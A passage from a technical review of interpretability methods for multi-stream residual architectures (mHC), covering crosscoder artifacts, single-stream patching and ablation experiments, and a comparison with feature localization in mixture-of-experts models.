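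Joining all the streams leaves nothing out but quadruples the size of the dictionary. The same holds for a crosscoder. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues calculated in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024) that training a crosscoder takes as much compute as training a separate SAE for every site, each with as many features as the crosscoder. On an 18-layer model, their crosscoder made better use of a fixed number of features than separate SAEs did, but at large budgets it needed about twice the compute to reach the same loss.

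### How a crosscoder treats a spread feature

A crosscoder for four streams is an SAE on the joined streams with a different sparsity penalty. Let $f$ be a feature's activation and $d_s$ the part of its decoder direction that belongs to stream $s$. The two penalties are

$$f\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_s \|d_s\|^2} \quad\text{(joined)}, \qquad f\textstyle\sum_s \|d_s\| \quad\text{(crosscoder)}.$$

Lindsey and colleagues used the second version in all their experiments. They suggest that the first may be better when finding site-specific features is not important.

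The French-text feature has weights 1.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Complete averaging reduces its joined length from 1.62 to 1 but leaves the sum of its four lengths at 2. The crosscoder penalty for this feature therefore stays the same, even though the feature now explains less of the state.

This can push weak features out of the dictionary. Suppose the penalty has a coefficient of 0.4 and we consider one feature by itself. If the feature has strength $a_s$ in stream $s$, the best reconstruction there minimizes $(a_s - c_s)^2 + 0.4\,c_s$, which gives

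$$c_s = \max(a_s - 0.2,\; 0).$$

A feature in a single stream disappears from the dictionary if its strength is below 0.2. After complete averaging, each stream holds a quarter of the feature, so the threshold for its original strength rises fourfold to 0.8, even though its direction hasn't changed. If averaging shrinks the whole state equally and the researcher scales it back to its earlier length, the threshold only doubles. A dictionary trained on the stream mean avoids this problem.

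Comparing a crosscoder's decoder vectors across streams is also a simple way to check how a feature spread. A block writes the same direction $v$ to every stream, and mixing doesn't change $v$, so a feature written by one block should have four parallel decoder vectors. Clearly different directions would suggest that several blocks wrote the feature. Across layers, by contrast, Lindsey and colleagues found that the directions of most features drift substantially. If the four vectors are parallel, a decoder would need only one direction and four weights per feature, which is 4,100 numbers in DeepSeek-V4-Flash instead of 16,384.

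Even with parallel vectors, each feature would still have one fixed set of stream weights. If a block writes "French" to the first stream for half of the tokens and to the second for the rest, the crosscoder must either learn two features or use average weights that are wrong for both groups.

### A dominant stream in small models

Alimaskina and colleagues trained mHC-lite models with the same sizes and learning rates as Yang and Gao. They mostly analyzed a medium model with 12 layers and about 120 million parameters, trained on 1.3 billion tokens of OpenWebText.

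The mixers exchange a noticeable amount between streams at the start of the network, but most later ones stay close to the identity. The third stream (stream 2, counting from 0) soon supplies most of each block's input and receives most of each block's output. With little mixing, these outputs stay there, so in deeper layers the third stream's norm becomes much larger than the others'. A stream with a larger norm contributes more to a block's input even when the read weights are equal, which could reinforce the imbalance.

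Alimaskina and colleagues also measured how sharply each stream turns from token to token. For a stream with state $x_t$ at token $t$, the curvature is the average angle between the steps $x_t - x_{t-1}$ and $x_{t+1} - x_t$. Curvature is lowest in the third stream across many layers, which they take as a sign that this stream carries a more stable representation.

A stream's curvature could also be high simply because blocks rarely write to it. Such a stream still consists largely of token embeddings, which change abruptly from one word to the next. If successive states were unrelated random vectors, the angle would be about 120 degrees.

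To find features, they trained a crosscoder at every even layer from 0 to 10. They assigned each feature to the stream where its decoder vector is longest, then counted the features in each stream. The fourth stream has most of the features in the earliest layers, and the third has most of them from layer 4 onward. They plot each stream's share but do not give the numbers.

To see whether the imbalance depends on having four streams, they also trained standard mHC models with 2, 4, 8 and 16 streams. One stream dominated most strongly when there were two. With 16, the models spread reading and writing over more streams, though still far from evenly. They repeated the measurements of reading, writing and length for these models, but not the crosscoder analysis.

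### What the longest decoder vector shows

The length of a decoder vector depends on the length of the activations it reconstructs. If one stream is a copy of another multiplied by 2.5, every feature needs a decoder vector 2.5 times as long in the larger stream. Suppose four streams contain the same features, but their activations have lengths 10, 4, 4 and 4. Assigning each feature to the stream where its decoder vector is longest would put every feature in the first stream, although each has an effective stream count of 3.3.

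A long stream also has more influence on training. In this example it accounts for 68 percent of the total squared length, so reconstructing it well reduces the loss most, and the crosscoder may use most of its features for that stream.

Lindsey and colleagues avoided this by rescaling each layer's activations separately, so that every layer counted about equally. Poduval and colleagues rescaled theirs for the same reason. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, noticed the effect when comparing a base model with its chat version. The chat version's larger activations shifted the comparison of decoder lengths toward the chat model.

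Alimaskina and colleagues do not report whether they rescaled the streams. They found that the third stream is much longer than the others in deeper layers, and that most features are assigned to it. If they did not rescale the streams, the crosscoder result could largely reflect this difference in length. They also omit the dictionary size, sparsity setting and reconstruction error, so readers cannot judge how much of the state the features explain.

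Rescaling changes what the assignment means. With raw activations, the longest decoder vector shows which stream carries most of the feature's signal. After rescaling, it shows the stream in which the feature makes up the largest share, even though no block may read much from that stream. To find what the next block receives, a researcher could multiply each raw decoder length by the block's read weight for that stream.

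Choosing the longest vector also hides how close the choice was. Minder and colleagues use a score that can show when a feature is shared. For two sites with decoder lengths $p$ and $q$ it is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{p-q}{\max(p,q)}\right).$$

They treat a feature as exclusive to the first site if its score is at least 0.9, which requires $q$ to be at most a fifth of $p$. Lengths of 10 and 4 give a score of 0.8, so none of the features in the example would count as exclusive.

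Even this score can be misleading when training penalizes decoder lengths. With the penalty from the earlier calculation, the French-text feature's lengths of 1.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 become 1.4, 0, 0 and 0. The feature then seems to exist only in the first stream, although a fifth of its total length is in the other three. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. They also describe latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept with a separate feature for each site. The penalty doesn't discourage this, because it is the same for two features that each have length 1 at a different site as for one feature that has length 1 at both.

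Both problems occurred in their experiments on Gemma 2 2B. Many features that seemed exclusive to the chat model were also present in the base model. The problems almost disappeared with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features per batch and does not penalize length. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses BatchTopK for this reason. It also notes that standard crosscoders do not enforce exclusivity during training, and that researchers infer it afterwards from the decoder lengths.

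Minder and colleagues also developed a test that would carry over to streams. Take a feature's decoder vector $d$ from the stream it seems to belong to, and find the multiple that best explains another stream $s$:

$$\beta_s = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \big\|\beta f(t)\,d - x_s(t)\big\|^2.$$

Dividing this by the value for the original stream gives a ratio near 0 if the feature is absent from stream $s$ and near 1 if it is equally strong there. One would still need to account for differences in stream length, but the test can detect a feature whose decoder vector has shrunk to zero.

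Decoder lengths can also overstate how many layers a feature depends on. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers of four ordinary language models. The decoder lengths suggested that a typical feature extended over more than seven layers, on a scale from 1 to 8. They then erased one layer at a time from the crosscoder's input and measured how much each feature's activation changed. By that measure, a typical feature depended on only about two layers. The results can differ because the decoder shows where a feature helps with reconstruction, while the feature's activation depends on the encoder, which can read from fewer layers. The same test, erasing one stream at a time, would be easy to add to the experiment of Alimaskina and colleagues.

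In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model tended to activate often and mix several meanings, which made them hard to interpret. If the same is true of features exclusive to one stream, counting the features in each stream would be a poor way to measure how many recognizable concepts it contains, so the features themselves need checking. Alimaskina and colleagues describe their features as interpretable but do not discuss individual ones.

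### Removing mixers and scaling the streams

Alimaskina and colleagues also tested how much their models need mixing. They fixed the mixers at the identity in most layers and left only every sixth layer trainable. In a separate change, called Learned Stream Scaling (LSS), they made the streams slightly different from the start. Instead of copying the embedding $x$ into every stream, the model multiplies each entry by a learned number close to one:

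$$x^{(s)} = x \odot h_s.$$

This adds only 3,072 parameters to the medium model. The table gives perplexities (lower is better) for the medium model and for a large model with 24 layers and 360 million parameters. All the models were trained on OpenWebText, so C4 tests them on a different kind of text.

| Model | Test text | Baseline | Mostly identity | LSS | LSS and mostly identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
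| mHC-lite, medium | OpenWebText | 26.22 | 25.93 | 25.65 | 25.88 |
| | C4 | 57.32 | 53.94 | 54.20 | 57.04 |
| mHC-lite, large | OpenWebText | 24.51 | 24.54 | 24.29 | 24.36 |
| | C4 | 50.95 | 55.15 | 51.23 | 52.18 |
| mHC, medium | OpenWebText | 26.44 | 26.72 | 26.08 | 25.74 |
| | C4 | 58.62 | 57.72 | 54.91 | 55.16 |
| mHC, large | OpenWebText | 24.61 | 24.45 | 22.78 | 24.35 |
| | C4 | 55.39 | 51.38 | 49.14 | 53.37 |

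On OpenWebText, removing most of the mixing changes perplexity by at most 0.3 in either direction. Five training runs of the medium mHC-lite model differed by about 0.08, so some of these changes are real but small. The results on C4 are erratic, and removing most of the mixing makes the large mHC-lite model 8 percent worse but the large mHC model 7 percent better. These models probably gain little from mixing on the kind of text they trained on.

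LSS lowers perplexity on OpenWebText in all four models, and on WikiText-103 as well. The gain for the large mHC model is suspiciously big. Its loss drops by 0.077, while the other three models' losses drop by between 0.009 and 0.022. Replacing a single stream with mHC lowered the loss of Yang and Gao's large model by only 0.044. The 0.077 drop needs to be confirmed with another training run before anyone relies on it. The medium mHC-lite model did keep most of its advantage when Alimaskina and colleagues trained it for longer, with LSS lowering perplexity from 22.16 to 21.76 at 5.2 billion tokens.

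They argue that LSS makes mixing more useful, since removing the mixers tends to hurt performance more when the streams start out different. That holds for both mHC-lite models on OpenWebText, but the medium mHC model with LSS did better without most of its mixing. The evidence that LSS makes stream lengths more equal is clearer.

That makes LSS a good test of the crosscoder result. Features should spread out when the stream lengths become more equal if they follow length, but the third stream should keep most of them if it has a special role of its own. Alimaskina and colleagues report no crosscoders for the LSS models.

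### Concentrated features or idle streams

Even if most features really are in the third stream, they are not necessarily easier to find than in an ordinary transformer, because a model that hardly uses three of its four streams is close to a single-stream model. The usual tools should work about as well on the dominant stream as on an ordinary residual stream, but this would not show the effects of mixing, since little mixing takes place.

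The feature shares also describe only the features the crosscoders recovered. Even if a crosscoder misses half of what the model represents, 90 percent of the features it did recover could be in one stream.

The weaker streams probably contribute to the model's performance. Yang and Gao's medium single-stream model had a perplexity of about 28.1, compared with 25.9 for their mHC-lite model trained on the same text. This gap would be hard to explain if the extra streams did nothing, although the learned read and write weights might help even with one stream. A dictionary trained only on the dominant stream could therefore miss something that improves the model's predictions.

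### Why DeepSeek-V4-Flash has no single dominant stream

In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the dominant stream changes with depth, and streams that a block barely uses still differ in direction from the others. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao and colleagues suggest that model scale and the training regime may explain why this model differs from the small ones. The mHC-lite design is a less likely explanation, since Alimaskina and colleagues found a similar imbalance with standard mHC.

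DeepSeek-V4-Flash has over 2,000 times as many parameters as the medium model, and DeepSeek trained it on about 25,000 times as many tokens. Alimaskina and colleagues found that mixing increased slowly as they trained on more data, though it remained weak at 5.2 billion tokens. With much longer training, the early mixers might exchange enough between streams for one stream to take over from another. The training data also differs, but no experiment has isolated its effect.

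Depth could also matter. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same stream often stays dominant over several neighbouring layers, and a 12-layer model has fewer layers in which the dominant stream can change. Even so, most features in the 12-layer model move from the fourth stream to the third by layer 4.

Initialization may also help explain why one stream dominates. Alimaskina and colleagues describe the streams as interchangeable at the start, but Yang and Gao's setup favours one at each sublayer. They set the constants that determine the read and write weights to −1 for three streams and to 1 for the fourth. The sigmoid function converts these to read weights of 0.27 and 0.73, so the favoured stream has about 2.7 times the weight of each of the others. If the same stream is favoured throughout the network and the mixers start near the identity, that stream has an advantage before training begins.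 Yang and Gao do not specify whether the favoured stream varies with depth. If Alimaskina and colleagues kept this setup, the dominance they observed may be partly due to initialization. Training the same model with equal constants, or with a different favoured stream at each depth, would test this.

If the mixers instead start near another permutation and stay there, as in *cmHC*, outputs wouldn't build up in one stream even if every sublayer favored the same one, because the mixers keep moving earlier outputs to other streams. The dominant stream may therefore depend on how both the mixers and the read and write weights are initialized.

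### The missing comparison with a single stream

A literature search found no SAE or crosscoder results for a large mHC model, and no reconstruction or probing scores that compare dictionaries on an mHC model with dictionaries on a matched single-stream model. Without such scores, the experiment by Alimaskina and colleagues can't show whether features have become harder to find.

A small comparison could use the three models from the attention-head experiments, whose weights Christopher Kinoshita (Realmbird) has published. In *mhc interp 1 previous token heads become attention sinks*, he writes that he has trained SAEs on all three, but he does not report results from them. He also plans to train autoencoders that predict one stream from another, which would show how much the streams duplicate each other.

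A fair comparison should begin with the same kind of SAE on the single residual stream and on the mHC model's stream mean. Starting with a crosscoder would confuse the effect of having several streams with the effect of the crosscoder itself, since Demou and colleagues found that standard crosscoders scored below ordinary SAEs on probing tasks even in models with one residual stream. Their improved version shares structure between sites and randomly hides some of them during training, which raised the scores by 10 to 30 points. But hiding streams at random would encourage features that the crosscoder can read from several streams, so it could make the features look more spread out than they are.

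The comparison also needs more than one score. Poduval and colleagues found that their modified dictionaries explained less of the activations than ordinary SAEs, but Pythia-1.4B predicted text better when they replaced its clean activations with the modified dictionaries' reconstructions. A researcher could run the same test on an mHC model, first with a dictionary on the mean of the streams, leaving the differences between streams untouched, and then with a dictionary on all four streams.

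## Patching, removing and restoring single streams

A dictionary describes what the streams contain, but the model may not use all of it. To find out which streams affect the output, researchers have to change them. Peng and colleagues did this with the mHC model they trained, which follows the design of GPT-2. It has 36 layers, 781 million parameters and four streams of 1,280 entries each, numbered 0 to 3. They trained it on about 3.2 billion tokens of Dolma, a collection of web pages, books, code and academic papers. That is about four tokens per parameter, compared with more than 110 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the model is weak for its size.

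### Which streams resemble each other

Peng and colleagues first compared the streams using centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two streams on the same tokens, with one row per token and the average of each column subtracted. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, explain that this amounts to recording how alike every pair of tokens is in each stream and then comparing the two records. The score is 1 if the streams arrange the tokens in the same way and 0 if their activations are uncorrelated.

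CKA doesn't depend on which directions the streams use. If stream 2 were a rotated copy of stream 0, the score would be 1, although a probe trained on one stream would probably fail on the other. Cosine similarity, the measure behind the DeepSeek-V4-Flash results, compares the two vectors for each token directly and would detect the rotation. Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA is invariant only to rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. Stretching some directions more than others changes the score, so Peng and colleagues are wrong to describe CKA as unaffected by any invertible linear transformation.

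In the middle layers, the CKA scores form a checkerboard because streams 0 and 2 resemble each other, as do streams 1 and 3. These groups are fully formed by layer 12 and fade toward the end of the network, where all four streams become alike. The streams may converge because the network has a single output. In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, streams that served the same search objectives stayed highly similar throughout the network. When half of the streams served one objective and half the other, the two halves diverged in the last layers.

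The grouping may be specific to this model. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* found no pair of streams in DeepSeek-V4-Flash that stayed closely aligned at every depth. Stream numbers also don't correspond between models.

Two streams can have a high CKA score without containing the same features, because the strongest features dominate the score. Suppose stream 0 contains "French" with strength 3 and a date feature with strength 1. The two features are independent, equally common and lie along perpendicular directions. Stream 2 contains only "French", also with strength 3. The CKA between the two streams is still 0.99.

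### Patching one stream at one layer

For the patching experiment, Peng and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differ in a single noun, verb or adjective, and patched one stream at one layer at a time. They measured how much each patch changed the model's next-token probabilities using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Researchers often check instead whether patching changes a factual answer, but only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts passed the knowledge check for this model, which was too few for that test.

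Patching streams 0 and 2 changed the predictions more than patching streams 1 and 3. Most effects were small or faded with depth, but patching stream 2 still had a strong effect well into the middle layers.

If patching stream 2 has a larger effect than patching the others, later blocks could be reading stream 2 more strongly, or stream 2 could differ more between the two prompts. If the mixers blended all the streams before the next block read them, only the size and direction of the change would matter, not which stream the researcher patched. Dividing each effect by the size of the change would help distinguish the two explanations.

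### Removing two streams and restoring one

The main experiment borrows a design from genetics, where researchers disable a gene and then reintroduce it to see whether the lost function returns. Peng and colleagues set two streams to zero at one layer and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. They then restored one of the two from its stored activation and measured again, keeping the mixing matrices fixed at their values from the undisturbed run. If streams $i$ and $j$ are removed and $i$ is restored,

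$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL with only } j \text{ removed}}{\text{KL with both removed}}.$$

For example, if removing both streams gives a KL divergence of 2 and restoring one lowers it to 0.5, the recovery is 75 percent. The table gives the average recovery over layers for each pair. The last column shows the total damage from removing each stream separately, as a percentage of the damage from removing both.

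| Pair | Recovery from restoring the lower-numbered stream | Recovery from restoring the higher-numbered stream | Separate removals, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.4% | 58.7% | 57% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6% | 74.8% | 45% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1% | 66.5% | 62% |
| 1 and 2 | 58.5% | 81.1% | 60% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6% | 82.4% | 51% |
| 2 and 3 | 72.8% | 71.5% | 56% |

Restoring one stream of a removed pair is the same as removing only the other. With streams 1 and 3 removed, restoring stream 3 recovers 82.4 percent of the joint damage, so removing stream 1 alone does 17.6 percent of it. Restoring stream 1 recovers 66.6 percent, so removing stream 3 alone does 33.4 percent. Removing stream 3 therefore does about twice as much damage as removing stream 1, although the two are similar by CKA. The recoveries for streams 0 and 2 are closer, and Peng and colleagues treat that pair as redundant. They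 conclude that similar streams are not necessarily interchangeable.

That conclusion holds, but the other pairs suggest a different reason for the imbalance, which is that stream 1 is the least important of the four, whatever its partner. The three most uneven pairs all include stream 1, while the most even pair is 2 and 3, which belong to different groups.

Similarity seems to matter more for the last column. The two pairs from the same group have the lowest totals, 45 and 51 percent, which suggests that their effects on the output overlap most. The evidence is only suggestive because the groups exist in the middle layers, while the table averages over all layers.

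The recoveries also make the streams look more redundant than they are. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the model's scores for the next token. Suppose two streams shift those scores in the same direction by the same amount. Removing one changes the scores half as much as removing both, and therefore produces a quarter of the KL divergence. The recovery is then 75 percent, even though half the effect is still missing.

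Under this rule, if the streams' effects are additive, the damage from removing them separately adds up to at least 50 percent of the damage from removing them together. Only streams 0 and 2 fall below that, so only they show signs that one stream compensates for the loss of the other. The rule is only a rough guide here, though, because removing whole streams causes large changes.

### How copies hide a feature from ablation

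The same arithmetic applies to a single feature. Suppose mixing has spread the "French" feature evenly over four streams and later blocks read all of them equally. Removing the feature from one stream takes away a quarter of the signal, so by the square rule it produces only a sixteenth of the KL divergence produced by removing it from all four. A researcher who tried each stream in turn would find four small effects and might conclude that the model hardly uses the feature.

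In general, the four single-stream effects, as fractions of the full effect, add up to the sum of the squared shares, which is one divided by the effective stream count. For the evenly spread feature, they add up to a quarter of the full effect. When the shares are 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, they add up to about 66 percent, almost all of it from the first stream. Comparing single-stream removals with removal from all streams would therefore give a causal estimate of how widely a feature is spread, as long as the changes are small and blocks read the streams about equally. Removing the direction $v$ from all four streams at once avoids the underestimate, even if the researcher doesn't know where the feature is.

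Besides copies that are already active, which are the simpler form of redundancy, ordinary transformers have backup components that matter more when another component is removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help produce "Mary". Removing all three reduces the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups too does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest.

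To find such backups, Gong and colleagues first remove the main components and then measure how much more each remaining component matters than it did before. This method identified the known backup heads much better than any score taken from the intact model. A researcher could test streams the same way by removing "French" from stream 0 and checking whether removing it from stream 2 then does more damage than it does when stream 0 is intact.

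Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components already oppose the ablated component in the intact model, and that the ablation relieves this opposition rather than switching them on. The same could happen between streams, since one block may write $v$ mainly to stream 0 while another writes $-v$ mainly to stream 2. Removing only the first contribution would then measure something different from removing $v$ everywhere.

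### Better replacements than zero

Ordinary text never makes an entire stream zero, so setting a stream to zero creates a state the model did not encounter in training. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common interventions push activations outside their normal range. The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, but it can also activate pathways the model doesn't normally use.

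Zeroing also interacts with normalization. If all four streams were identical and a block read them equally, removing two would halve the block's input, and normalization would restore the input to its original length. The block's output would be unchanged but twice as large relative to what remained in the streams. Some of the measured damage may come from this change in relative size rather than from lost information.

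A milder method replaces a stream with its average over many texts. *Stream Recursion Model (SRM)* (2026) did this in a different multi-stream architecture with sixteen streams, and the KL divergence ranged from 0.013 to 0.155 bits across streams. The average effect per stream was 65 percent smaller than in a medium-sized version of the model, which suggests that influence is spread over more streams in larger models. If the same is true of mHC models, removing single streams would reveal even less in large models than in the one Peng and colleagues studied.

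Ahmad and colleagues go further and treat every replacement as a dose. Take two prompts that differ only in the feature of interest, and let $a$ and $a'$ be the amounts of $v$ in one stream on the first and second prompt. The researcher runs the first prompt with the amount set to

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{1+\lambda}{2}\,a + \frac{1-\lambda}{2}\,a'.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ nothing changes, at $\lambda = 0$ the two prompts no longer differ in this amount, and at $\lambda = -1$ the amount comes entirely from the second prompt. Setting the amount to zero corresponds to a different $\lambda$ for every prompt, sometimes far outside this range. In experiments on individual neurons and similar components, effects within the range were close to linear in $\lambda$, so a few values were enough to estimate a slope. Comparing slopes would be a fairer test of stream 1, which may look unimportant partly because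 zeroing it makes a smaller change.

Even a moderate dose can create an unnatural combination, because strongly mixed streams normally represent older features similarly. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) show that how far a changed activation is from normal ones is a poor guide to whether the intervention worked through the model's usual mechanism. They instead restrict later neurons to their normal ranges and check how much of the effect disappears. This works well when individual neurons leave those ranges, but less reliably when only their combination is unusual.

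### Other ways to improve the test

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that corrupting parts of an intact run cannot find every path when several paths are each sufficient alone. Restoring parts of a corrupted run finds these paths but misses some that work only together, so researchers need both tests. Peng and colleagues always leave at least two of the four streams intact. A stricter restoration test would replace all four streams with those from a different prompt, then restore one. High recovery would show that this stream is sufficient on its own.

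Holding the mixing matrices fixed prevents an artificial state from producing artificial matrices. As in circuit tracing, it also hides any effect a stream has by changing the matrices, so the experiment is worth repeating with recomputed matrices. The difference might be small, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash predicts almost as well with averaged early mixing matrices.

Averaging over many kinds of text may hide what individual streams do. In *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026) added four streams to OLMo-2, an ordinary pretrained model with about one billion parameters, and trained only the connections between them. They then disabled one stream at a time on prompts about grammar, capital cities, names and common phrases. The most important stream varied with the prompt, and they found little sign that one stream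 dominated overall. They note that this may be specific to fine-tuning, since earlier studies of pretrained models had not compared kinds of prompts.

Peng and colleagues removed whole streams from one small model, so their results show which streams the model depends on but not where any particular feature is. Features can also be removed in pairs. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) removed dictionary features from a model of gene activity, alone and in groups. Removing two related features together had 74 percent of the summed effect of removing each alone, and removing three together had 59 percent. In the stream experiment, by contrast, joint removal did more damage than the separate removals combined. A joint effect can fall below the sum when removing one feature already causes most of the damage that removing the other would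 cause.

The public mHC model is suitable for such an experiment if the task is simple enough. Subject–verb agreement is a good candidate because Liu and Chen used it even with GPT-2 small. A researcher could find the direction for a plural subject, change its amount in one, two and all four streams, and measure the model's preference for "are" over "is". That preference is a difference between two scores, so the effects of small changes should add up unless some component compensates.

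## A comparison: where features lie in mixture-of-experts models

Parallel streams divide the state a model carries from block to block. Most large language models also divide the blocks. In a mixture-of-experts model, many small feed-forward networks, called experts, replace one large network, and each token passes through only a few of them. Researchers have studied experts much more than streams, and their results give some idea of how much it helps to know which part of a model a feature belongs to.

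### Selecting and averaging

A small linear map, the router, scores every expert from the block's input $x$. The layer runs only the $k$ experts with the highest scores and combines their outputs:

$$y = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top }k} p_j\,E_j(x),$$

where $E_j(x)$ is the output of expert $j$ and $p_j$ is its router weight. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which several of the studies below examine, has 48 such layers with 128 experts each, and runs 8 of them per token.

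The router weights in that model are positive and add up to one, so $y$ is a weighted average, much like the result of applying one row of a mixer to the streams. But 120 of the 128 experts contribute nothing to $y$, whereas an mHC mixer always combines all the streams.

Suppose expert 17 writes a "French" feature along direction $v$. A researcher who recorded the routing can attribute that contribution to expert 17 at any later depth. A stream number is less reliable for locating the feature at later depths, because mixing spreads the feature over the other streams.

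A feature's expert number identifies the component that wrote it, while its stream number identifies where the model currently holds it. Once the layer has added up the expert outputs, the residual stream has no separate place for each expert, so researchers still have to find its features by their directions.

### Superposition in toy models

A network uses superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) studied this in toy models that compress a list of independent, mostly inactive features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. A dense model (one without experts) with six dimensions represented ten of the 20 features, and a mixture of three experts with two dimensions each represented eight. Features in the mixture could interfere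 only with others in the same expert, whereas any two could interfere in the dense model.

They then gave several models 100 features and 20 dimensions in total. As they divided the dimensions among more experts (4, 10, then 20), the number of features per dimension fell toward one, the level at which features no longer need to overlap. The dense model's reconstruction loss was still 0.03 to 0.08 lower, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The mixtures had less superposition partly because they represented fewer features.

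Specialization was also incomplete. Among 1,000 experts from 100 trained models, 461 represented no feature cleanly and 387 represented exactly one. When the router's initial weights assigned particular features to each expert, the number with no clean feature fell to 335. Initialization may similarly influence which stream dominates in small mHC models.

In these toy models, each expert reconstructs all the features by itself. In a transformer, all experts write to the same residual stream, so their output directions must still share $d$ dimensions. The result therefore applies more to neurons inside experts than to the residual stream. Unmixed streams could similarly benefit residual directions, as in the example of the French and date features, but averaging would remove that benefit.

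### Single neurons in trained models

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested whether neurons in real experts are easier to interpret. They trained probes for 58 concepts on 12 models and limited each probe to between 1 and 64 neurons. If one neuron is enough to detect a concept, the concept isn't spread over many neurons.

Mixture models did better than dense models with similar numbers of active parameters, and the gap was largest for single-neuron probes. OLMoE-1B-7B also beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Models that run a smaller fraction of their experts had cleaner neurons. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 6 percent of its experts, scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 25 percent.

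However, the method favours mixtures in two ways. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues chose the best expert in the best layer, so OLMoE had 1,024 candidates (64 experts in each of 16 layers), while a dense model had only one per layer. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. If 95 percent of those tokens showed the concept, a probe that labelled every token positive would have an F1 score of 0.97. (F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive labels that are correct.) That score would come mostly from the router's selection of tokens. It would still be useful to an analyst who knows the routing, but it would be weaker evidence about the neurons themselves.

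Some developers design mixture-of-experts models so that their parts are interpretable. Chaudhari and colleagues describe MoE-X, which uses wide experts and a router that accounts for sparsity, and Monet, which greatly increases the number of experts. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) also pursues interpretable neurons through sparse routing. These designs may be less efficient. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) note in *RouterInterp* that very large numbers of experts can exceed what is optimal for a given amount of compute.

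### Few experts per feature, many features per expert

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, traced features back to the experts that wrote them. They trained sparse autoencoders with about a million features each on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Before its cutoff, an autoencoder's feature activation is a linear function of the layer output, plus a constant. It therefore splits exactly into one contribution per expert:

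$$f_i = \sum_j p_j\,(e_i \cdot E_j(x)) + b_i,$$

where $e_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ reads and $b_i$ is the constant. Zhuo and colleagues kept the positive contributions, converted them into shares and averaged these over 1.5 billion tokens. They say an expert dominates a feature if its normalized average share is at least 20 percent.

| Dominant experts per feature | Layer 4 | Layer 30 | Layer 46 |
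|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7% | 14% | 4% |
| one | 57% | 62% | 57% |
| two | 33% | 23% | 36% |
| three or more | 3% | 1% | 4% |

Uneven router weights don't explain this concentration. At layer 30, the largest router weight averages 0.23, but the largest contribution to an active feature averages 0.51. The effective stream count, computed from the average shares of the eight active experts, is about 7 for the router weights and about 3 for the contributions.

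Some of the concentration is automatic for rare features. A feature active on a single token can receive contributions from only eight experts, and the largest share would usually be well above 20 percent. A stricter test would count only features active in many different texts.

An analyst who knows the expert can infer much less about the feature. The figures for layer 30 imply that an average expert dominates about 9,000 of the autoencoder's features. Zhuo and colleagues used a language model to label samples of these features and found that most experts concentrated on a few themes. One expert handled Java and Android code, another front-end web code, and another geography and weather.

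Lasy and colleagues found much less coherence in what causes the router to choose an expert. For each expert, they took the 20 autoencoder features that best predicted its selection, then grouped the descriptions of all experts' features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B, compared with about 16.6 if features were assigned at random. One expert, for example, responded both to C preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices.

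They argue that unrelated features can share an expert with little interference because those features rarely occur together. They predict that a true domain specialist would cover a single cluster. That is too strict, since a subject like medicine could cover several of the 50 clusters, but 11 clusters is closer to what random assignment would produce than to one coherent subject.

The two studies measure different things. Zhuo and colleagues describe what an expert writes, while Lasy and colleagues describe which tokens it receives, and an expert could receive tokens about spices without writing much in response. The models also differ in their number of experts per layer, with 128 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 64 in OLMoE and 32 in gpt-oss-20b. Having more experts reduces the need for unrelated features to share one.

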